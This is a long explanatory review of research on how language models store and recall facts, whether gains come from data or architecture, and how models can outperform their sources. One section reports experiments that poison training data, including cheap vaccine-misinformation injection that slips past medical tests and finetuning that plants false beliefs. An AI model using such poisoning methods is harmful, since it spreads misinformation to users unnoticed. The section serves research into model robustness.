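Calderon and colleagues interpret the curse differently, concluding that the models they tested had stored associations in both directions and only struggled to recall them in reverse. Nearly every model found reverse questions harder than direct ones. But when the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

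Multiple-choice questions may not be able to establish this. A model that sees Oasis among the options could start from the band and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which requires only the forward fact. The fictional-celebrity experiment also counts against the idea that learning a fact in one direction automatically stores it in the other, since the correct name was no more probable than a random one after training.

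In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied what changes inside a model when training fixes the reversal curse. They hid parts of each fact and trained models to fill them in. After this training, a BERT model correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about the fictional celebrities, and a version of Gemma 3 answered 45%. When the models never had to predict the entity that came first in the original fact during training, accuracy on its reversal fell to zero.

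Even after successful training, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier often could not distinguish the pair from two separate facts. The team concludes that the models had probably stored the two directions as separate entries, although the test could have missed a nonlinear connection. The experiments used small models and artificial facts, so the result may not hold for GPT-5. If it does, a model that fails to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis may lack that entry, even though it has stored the one from Oasis to the Boardwalk.

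### Why thinking helps with simple facts

With thinking, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. This is surprising because the answer takes no calculation or chain of deductions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. With thinking on, the models were more likely to give at least one correct answer, even when allowed as many as 100 attempts. Thinking therefore produced answers that the models rarely or never reached by guessing repeatedly without it.

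Some of the gain came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Making the filler longer helped only up to a point, and it never matched real thinking.

The content of the thinking mattered too. The model often listed possible answers or recalled related facts before answering. The researchers extracted those facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. With this short list, the model recovered most of the gain from thinking. Listing candidates may also explain why thinking helps with reverse questions, since a model could name several Manchester bands and check where each first played.

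Recalling related facts can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts a model recalled in its thinking, and found that false ones made a wrong final answer more likely. Some kinds of thinking also help less than others. When Calderon and colleagues merely prompted the Gemma 3 models to reason first, most became more likely to find the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

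### Wikipedia facts and little-cited researchers

If strong models have stored nearly all the facts, it is puzzling that the number of obscure facts they get right still depends so heavily on their size. The choice of facts probably explains much of the difference between these two findings. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, and even their least-visited pages are encyclopedia articles. The seventh and hardest tier of Li's questions includes computer scientists with a median of 325 citations, about whom there may be little text beyond their own papers.

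The studies agree more closely on small models. Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, as we would expect if capacity limits how many facts a model can store. The strongest models may be large enough to store nearly everything in WikiProfile, while many of Li's obscure facts may still not fit or may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the models to learn.

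The tests also measure different things. Li asked each question without a supporting passage, so a model that had stored a fact but couldn't recall it was marked wrong. This probably happened with at least some of the obscure facts. On the sixth tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without thinking and 46.4% with it, and many of the extra correct answers must already have been in its parameters.

That model was an exception, however. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain was 2.3 percentage points. The gain was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. If models had stored many of the hardest facts, we would expect thinking to recover some of them, as it did with the Wikipedia facts. This suggests that most of the hardest facts are missing, but doesn't prove it, because thinking also failed to recover many of the WikiProfile facts that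 models had encoded. A better test would be to give a model part of a web page about each researcher and see whether it can fill in the missing fact.

The remedy depends on whether the fact is missing or out of reach. For facts like those in WikiProfile, a developer can reword the training text, state facts in both directions, train the model to recall them or let it think before answering. None of these methods can recover a fact about a little-cited researcher that the model never stored. Getting that fact right would take more mentions in the training text, a larger model or a search engine.

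Thinking can help a model recall facts it has encoded, but it takes a lot of extra computation. The strongest models in WikiProfile could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by thinking, so a developer must either have the model think on every question or train it to recognise when it needs to.

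## Do gains come from better data or from better architectures?

Each new generation of language models has done better than the last, but developers usually change the training text, the architecture and the amount of computation at once. That makes it hard to test jbetker's claim that only the dataset determines a model's behaviour. To find out what each contributes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

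### The same books in different transcriptions

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an experiment in which only the quality of the text changed. The researchers were building talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. All of that text came from paper, so software had to convert scanned pages into characters, and the standard programs make many mistakes on complicated layouts and poor scans. For example, one machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* renders "emerald green" as "e^merald ^reen".

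The team trained models on the same old texts in different transcriptions, with the same amount of computation, and averaged the results over 63 tests. Raw machine transcriptions gave 30% of the learning efficiency of human ones. Cleaning up the text with simple pattern-matching rules raised that to about 70%. The announcement calls this percentage "learning efficiency" in one place and "performance" in another. If it refers to computation, training on the raw text takes more than three times as much. If it refers to test results, models trained on the raw text did less than a third as well. Either way, the loss comes from the transcriptions in the dataset, because the underlying books were the same.

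More accurate transcription software exists, but it relies on modern AI models, which inserted modern facts into the old text, so the team is developing its own system. The team also trained a model of the same design as talkie on modern web pages, using the same amount of computation, and it did better than talkie. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the team suspects that transcription errors and differences in subject matter account for the rest.

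### Measuring gains in computation

Researchers usually compare better data with better architectures by how much computation each one saves. They count computation in arithmetic operations, often called FLOPs.

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with an old method, using more computation each time. Plotting their test scores against computation gives a rising curve. A better method reaches each score with less computation, so its curve lies to the left of the first. If the old method needs 8 × 10^18 operations to score 50% and the new one needs 2 × 10^18, the new method has a compute multiplier of 4. According to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, better training text shifts the curve in the same way as a better algorithm, so the same measure works for both.

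The multiplier is the same at every scale only if the curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with the amount of computation. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* An innovation might be worth only 1.1× in a training run of 10^20 operations but 4× in a run of 10^25, so a small experiment would make it look almost worthless.

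### Crossing old and new data with old and new designs

An experiment published in September 2026 used compute multipliers to compare public progress from 2019 to 2025. For each year, it used one published model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and one public dataset. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2025 recipe was OLMo-2's. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that had received enough upvotes on Reddit. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger share of the web, with a trained classifier selecting the pages most likely to improve a model.

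The experimenters then trained every recipe on every dataset, including the 2019 recipe on the 2025 text and the reverse. Their compute budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of text. Each model predicts text like its own training data best, which would have made comparing losses unfair, so they compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

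At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51× a year. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7, or 1.24× a year.

The experimenters also concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. At a budget of about 3 × 10^18 operations, they explained 88% of the variance in scores by adding a fixed amount for each dataset and a fixed amount for each recipe. New data therefore helped old designs about as much as new ones. But better data and new recipes evidently save some of the same computation. If the savings were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44× over the six years (12.0 × 3.7). When the experimenters changed both together, they measured only about 15× (1.57× a year).

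The Pile, a well-regarded collection from 22 sources that include patents, court opinions and research papers, scored below the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that such material does little to improve scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions in English. The datasets could have ranked differently on other tests, such as programming.

The largest compute budget in the experiment was also only about a ten-millionth of the 10^26 operations that a leading model might use, and data quality may matter more at this scale. A small model has limited capacity, so junk text crowds out useful facts, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with 100 million irrelevant people. A large model can absorb more mediocre text, and strict filtering can even harm it, because the developer may have to repeat the little text that remains dozens of times.

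Small experiments also miss much of what better architectures contribute. As models grow, training can become unstable or very slow, or run out of memory. Many design improvements since 2019 prevent these failures but save little or no computation in a run that would have worked anyway. For this reason, the experimenters reject the conclusion that data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 and that work on models mattered much less. They also did not test training on text written by models or commissioned from experts, which leading developers now use heavily.

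### Same loss, different test results

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked a narrower question. If two models predict ordinary text equally well, will they also do equally well on tests? They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each one, they compared the loss on general web text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. For models trained in the same way, the two losses followed a curve of the form

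L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^k + E_test

L_text and L_test are the two losses, E_text and E_test are the lowest values they can reach for models trained on that dataset, and K and k are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the training at a time. If the new models stay on the old curve, the change has not affected the relationship between text loss and test loss.

Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Replacing Llama with Mamba hardly moved it, although the two architectures work very differently. Llama is a transformer, which can access every earlier token directly, while Mamba carries forward a summary of fixed size. Changing the model's size, context length or training settings also made almost no difference. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. General loss is an average over five collections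 of text, and test loss is an average over five tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Training text | Architecture | General loss | Test loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
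| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, predicted general text less well than those trained on the Pile, but did much better on the tests. Most of the advantage came from MMLU and school science questions. On a test of everyday physical common sense, the models trained on C4, a broader collection of web pages, had the lowest loss. A dataset therefore affects which subjects a model is good at, as well as how good it is overall.

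This is strong evidence that data shapes what a model learns, but it doesn't show that architecture is unimportant. The curve relates one loss to another and leaves out the computation needed to reach either. An architecture that needed a hundred times as much computation to reach the same point would still lie on the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose their data for performance and their architecture for efficiency.

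The finding may also depend on conventional training methods. A few models that used the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens fell on noticeably different curves, possibly for that reason. The paper also cites an experiment in which gradually adding layers to a model during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy.

### The switch to transformers

The efficiency that these curves leave out can differ greatly between architectures. Before transformers arrived in 2017, many language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes on the same kind of web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times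 as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its curve was steeper.

Later improvements to the transformer didn't have this effect. The team took a modern transformer and put back older versions of four components, including the way it represents the order of tokens. This made training somewhat less efficient, but by about the same factor at every size tested. Most of the individual changes they tested improved efficiency by less than 2×, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains, much as in the experiment with recipes and datasets.

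Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the amount of computation that notable models used in 2023, about 10^22 operations. They estimate that training had become 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM. Switching to an early transformer accounts for 352×, and all the smaller innovations they counted account for 2.6×. The remaining 3.7× came from adopting the balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, which meant training smaller models on more of the same text. That gain therefore came from neither a better architecture nor better text. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and on that scale the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total.

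The 352× figure is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The estimate therefore extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published little on scaling up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

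The 72% is also a share of only the gains the team counted, which exclude better data. They did not vary the dataset, and they considered other researchers' estimates of its effect, mostly up to 3×, too uncertain to include. An earlier study put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000×, or 6.5 times the team's figure. The team lists better data selection among the possible reasons for the difference.

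These results conflict with the 2019–2025 experiment less than they first appear to. The oldest recipe in that experiment, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the largest architectural gain came before the period it covers. For later improvements to models, the two studies give similarly modest gains of 2.6× and 3.7×. Most likely, the switch to transformers brought a very large gain, and public datasets then improved more than public designs did, at least as measured in small models. If so, jbetker's claim is a reasonable approximation when comparing well-trained transformers with each other, but wrong about architectures in general.

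### What counts as algorithmic progress

Leading developers publish much less about their training methods, so outsiders have to rely on broader measures. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shares the company's figures for pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress.

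"Algorithmic progress" often means whatever improvement remains after subtracting the effect of more computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explicitly includes data quality and training techniques in the term. Rapid algorithmic progress in this sense is evidence that methods and data together have improved quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better architectures and how much from better data.

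The size of the remainder is uncertain too. Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2× and 50×. Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, of three estimates near 3× a year, two concern the resources needed to train a model and the third concerns those needed to run one.

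Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate its own efficiency gain. The company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well, a gain of about 3.3×. But at the 10^25 operations used for its 2025 model, the 2026 methods might only have matched what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5×. The gains differ because the new methods work better at larger scale. If the company also improved its training text between the two years, both figures would include the gain from that improvement.

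The newsletter's author suspects that better data explains much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency grew 10× a year, it should have improved about a million times between them, yet their architectures are not radically different. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with heavily processed text aimed at the tasks they cared about, and began spending billions of dollars on data. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress, and the author isn't sure that either better data or architectural gains that grow with scale can explain all of it.

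Some improvements come after pretraining. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan uses such cases to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add. Whether these gains come from data depends on whether "data" includes the tasks and scores used in reinforcement learning.

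A fall in pretraining loss is just as hard to attribute to either data or architecture. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. More computation, a better architecture, or training text that more closely resembled OpenAI's code could have caused this acceleration. Radar Digital reports that broader measures of capability did not accelerate to the same extent. One possible reason, suggested by the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, is that a change in training text can lower the loss on one kind of material without an equal benefit elsewhere.

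### Adding data quality to the loss formula

The 2022 loss formula has no term for data quality, so a garbled token counts as much as a clean one. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) add a number Q for the quality of the training data. To test their formula, they added several levels of artificial noise to the training data of translation models and next-token prediction models. Loss changed predictably with Q, and a substantially smaller model could reach the same loss with higher-quality data. As quality fell, the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally, so moderate corruption did limited harm.

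This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large losses from machine transcription in the talkie experiment. The garbled passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is more than moderately corrupted, and scanning errors aren't random. A bad scan or a complicated layout can ruin a whole page, while artificial noise may leave enough intact text around each error for a model to learn from.

When Ardalani and colleagues fitted a separate loss formula to each of their 23 datasets, the curves often crossed, so the dataset that was best for a small model could fall behind for a large one. A single number for quality would also miss this, because it would rank the datasets in the same order for models of every size. The best choice also depended on whether computation, model size or the supply of text was the limiting factor. With as much computation as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, the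 recommended number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between datasets.

Removing exact duplicates cut the text by only 17%, but Ardalani and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. They extrapolated this figure from models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is less certain than the general finding that repeated text wastes computation.

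An experiment at one small size may underestimate the gains from better data or a better architecture, because both can bring gains that grow with scale. In the fitted loss formula, the coefficients A and B set the size of the avoidable loss, while the exponents a and b set how quickly it shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Ardalani and colleagues report that in earlier studies, architecture mainly affected the coefficients, whereas their own changes to the data also affected the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues found a difference in exponents between LSTMs and transformers, but hardly any between older and newer transformers.

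A formula for average loss also cannot show which abilities have improved. Li's results suggest that the recent gains, whatever mixture of data, architecture and post-training produced them, were far larger in reasoning than in the recall of obscure facts.

### A claimed ceiling on knowledge

Some researchers have looked for tasks on which larger models stop improving. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two families of next-token transformers, Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20% across a 240-fold increase in size, although the loss fell by 31%. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that making these models larger than 1 or 2 billion parameters brings little benefit on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge.

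The flat scores are better described as a floor than a ceiling, because each question has four options and no model reached the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model that always favoured the same letter, for example, would score 20% if that letter was correct for a fifth of the questions. Its loss could still fall if it assigned better probabilities without changing which option it ranked first. The questions also cover high school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra, which require reasoning as well as knowledge, so they are a poor test of how many facts a model has stored.

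Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the measurements. Marín transferred attention patterns, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token, between two OPT models. Before the transfer, the models scored 50% and 43.8% on MMLU, more than twice their scores in the main experiment. All four MMLU scores from this second experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, as they would be if it had used only 16 questions. With so few questions, chance could shift a score by ten percentage points or more.

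Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and acknowledges that they did not cover newer models. Results from other models contradict the broader claim about knowledge. Rotaru's Romanian models kept improving on quiz questions up to the largest size, 6 billion parameters. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that overall MMLU scores rose from 32.4% for GPT-2 to 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

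Mathematics is only a small part of MMLU, so these totals do not directly refute the result for the mathematics questions. But later transformers have solved mathematics problems far harder than any in MMLU, so next-token transformers have no general limit at this level. OPT and Pythia may have scored low because of their size, their lack of post-training or their training text. The text plausibly explains part of Pythia's low scores, because Pythia was trained on the Pile. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models trained on a version of the Pile had about twice the loss on MMLU of models with the same architecture trained on educational web pages.

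## Can a model be more accurate than the people who wrote its data?

If a model can play chess no better than the people it imitates, a model trained on games between players rated 2000 will level off at 2000, however large it is. (Ratings are calculated from players' results, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the available points.) The same argument would apply to any subject, so a model that imitates people who are right 60% of the time should also be right 60% of the time.

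### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this argument in *Transcendence*, using chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next character in written game records. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. None received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to levels rated roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

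The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program uses the model's probabilities to choose a move. At a temperature of 1, the program follows the probabilities exactly, so it picks a move with a 20% probability one time in five. No model outperformed its sources at this setting. At 0.001, the program almost always picks the most probable move, and the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

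A model that imitates players can therefore become better than any of them. But the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on 2000-rated players would pass 2000, and the third model's failure is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Why a low temperature acts as a vote

Suppose that k players are equally likely to have supplied the training move for any position. The prediction with the lowest loss is then the average of what the players would do:

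f(y|x) = [f1(y|x) + f2(y|x) + … + fk(y|x)] / k

Here f1(y|x) is the probability that the first player makes move y in position x, and so on. A model that follows these probabilities exactly plays as if it picked a player at random before every move and copied that player. Its average result is the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved that, under these assumptions, no model beats all its sources at a temperature of 1.

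Lowering the temperature to τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so they add up to 1. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one always makes a particular blunder and the other always makes a different one. A model that averages the two players gives 40% to the right move and 30% to each blunder. At a temperature of 1, it is right 40% of the time, like the players. At 0.1 it is right about 90% of the time, and at 0.001 practically always. Lowering the temperature favors the right move because it has the highest average probability, since both players make it but only one makes each blunder.

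According to the theorem, a model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing its most probable answer earns a higher average reward than that expert does. Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds for a single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes guesses at random. It also holds for several experts who are each right in one area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of those areas.

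The proofs assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. They also assume that every expert answers the same range of questions, which isn't true of chess. After about move 15, most positions are new, so the model has no earlier moves to count as votes and has to rely on similar positions.

In 100 games played by the model capped at 1000, low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in certain positions. This uneven benefit fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder in different ways.

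The team suggests that the third model failed because its sources were too alike. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not play like a 2000-rated player who does. Moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating caps, but the team could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excluded most of the middle game. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so a small model that plays without seeing the board might be unable to get much past that rating with any data.

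### How much a vote can help

Suppose 101 sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. So the majority is right about 98% of the time.

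That figure depends on the errors being independent. If all 101 sources copied their answer from the same book, they count as one vote, which is right 60% of the time. If a common misconception makes each source right only 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding more sources with the same misconception makes a wrong majority even more likely.

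When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most sources are wrong. If 20% of sources give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among 40 wrong ones, the right answer appears ten times as often as any other.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated experts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They replaced the names in a network of Wikidata facts with invented ones, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts, believed a false version of each of the rest, and wrote paragraphs based on both. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed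 close to the experts' own. The researchers call the improvement over the experts denoising, and it requires many sources whose errors are unrelated.

### Sources with different expertise

A model can also be more accurate than its sources because people tend to write about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor with the opposite strengths. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 70%. Suppose the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the doctor wrote 90% of the medical text, with each writing the rest of the other's subject. A model that copies this mixture exactly scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% on both subjects. It doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because the expert on each subject wrote most of the text about it.

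Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They prove that, with two experts a and b, a model that copies the mixture can beat both only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

For each question, r_a and r_b are the expected rewards of experts a and b, and g_a and g_b are the probabilities that text on that question comes from each of them. The better expert on a subject must tend to write more about it.

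To test this, the team divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert more knowledge of some areas than others. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about the areas they knew best, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. It did worse when they wrote more about other areas. Skill selection therefore needs sources who have different areas of expertise and write mostly about those areas.

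Sometimes no single source has the answer. One expert may know who wrote a book, and another may know where that person was born, but neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues call answering such questions skill generalization. They trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on individual facts and on 80,000 examples that combined two facts from the same expert's area. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that combined facts from different experts, compared with about 20% for shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type.

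Accuracy rose with the number of training examples that combined facts, so skill generalization needs many such examples. Rewording the paragraphs about individual facts raised accuracy to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate answer, such as the author's name, raised it to over 60%. The experiment used invented names and simple template sentences, so the percentages may not carry over to real text.

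### Errors that many sources share

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. The main training sets contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

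Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rule. Smaller models scored below 50% even with random errors. In a similar experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the scores were 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with the false rule.

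Training on conflicting text therefore gave the truth a modest advantage over random errors and none over these consistent ones. The difference was larger when the model chose the most probable text. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. Random errors spread the probability of a wrong answer across many solutions, while the false rule concentrated it on one.

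When solutions based on the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At four to one, they preferred it in 90%. But with one false rule of a different kind, they preferred the correct solution slightly more often, in 55.6% of comparisons, and Krestnikov couldn't explain why. The first version of the paper argued that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew the evidence for this after finding that the main measure, which compared the correct solution with just one wrong one, gave models higher scores simply because the wrong answers were spread out.

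Ordinary language models show signs of the same problem. Krestnikov cites TruthfulQA, a 2022 test on which models repeated common falsehoods. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) reviews studies in which models produced familiar arguments against vaccines or for alternative cancer treatments, often with scientific-sounding explanations. These studies don't isolate the cause as Krestnikov's experiment does, but we would expect a vote to repeat popular errors.

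### Planted falsehoods

A small amount of false text can be enough to plant a false claim in a model, because most of the training data has nothing to do with the claim. In a 2025 experiment, Alber and colleagues at New York University added false medical articles to the Pile before training models on it. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 generated articles. This cost $5 and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The affected models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the damage.

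Tangermann's headline says that "the whole thing becomes compromised", which is too strong for a rise of 4.8%. The Pile also contains a lot of medical research, so the false articles probably made wrong answers somewhat more likely, but not the most likely answers to most questions.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted falsehoods much more heavily. After Llama 3.3 70B had finished its normal training, they trained it further on 40,000 generated documents describing a world in which one false claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

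The model learned to apply most of the 24 tested claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually kept to a claim after a warning that its recent training had included something false, and even when another model argued against the claim. It was less consistent with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

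For most claims, the effect appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. The same number of documents scattered through pretraining might have had less influence, so we can't infer from these figures how much text an attacker would need to put on the web. The contrast between cakes and gravity does suggest that a model is protected by more than the number of documents on each side. A false law of gravity conflicts with far more other text than a false oven temperature does. How firmly each false claim took hold could also be predicted fairly well from the likelihood the model initially assigned to it.

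### Can models learn which sources to trust?

A vote would work better if reliable sources counted for more. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with labelled biographies showed that a model can learn which sources are worth memorising, but everything in those biographies was true. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn which sources are accurate.

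Researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, this time with no questions or answers to show which were true. The model learned more from statements with the first tag.

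The effect was small but statistically significant, and larger in bigger models. The model may not have learned to rely on the first tag in general, because on one test it did even better with a third tag it had never encountered.

Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model was about as likely to adopt false claims whether they were attributed to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Consistency between the documents mattered more. This may be compatible with Krasheninnikov's result, because that model had seen evidence that one source was wrong, whereas Slocum's documents all agreed with each other.

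More recent experiments test how models weigh sources in a prompt, which matters when they answer from search results. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular news site gave a different figure and asked again. An ideal model would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. In nearly 670,000 trials, the models did barely better than chance at this, and a site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the source first.

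Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about invented people and places. Most models favored claims attributed to a government or newspaper over those attributed to individuals or social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, even though repetition adds no independent evidence. Further training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the original preferences.

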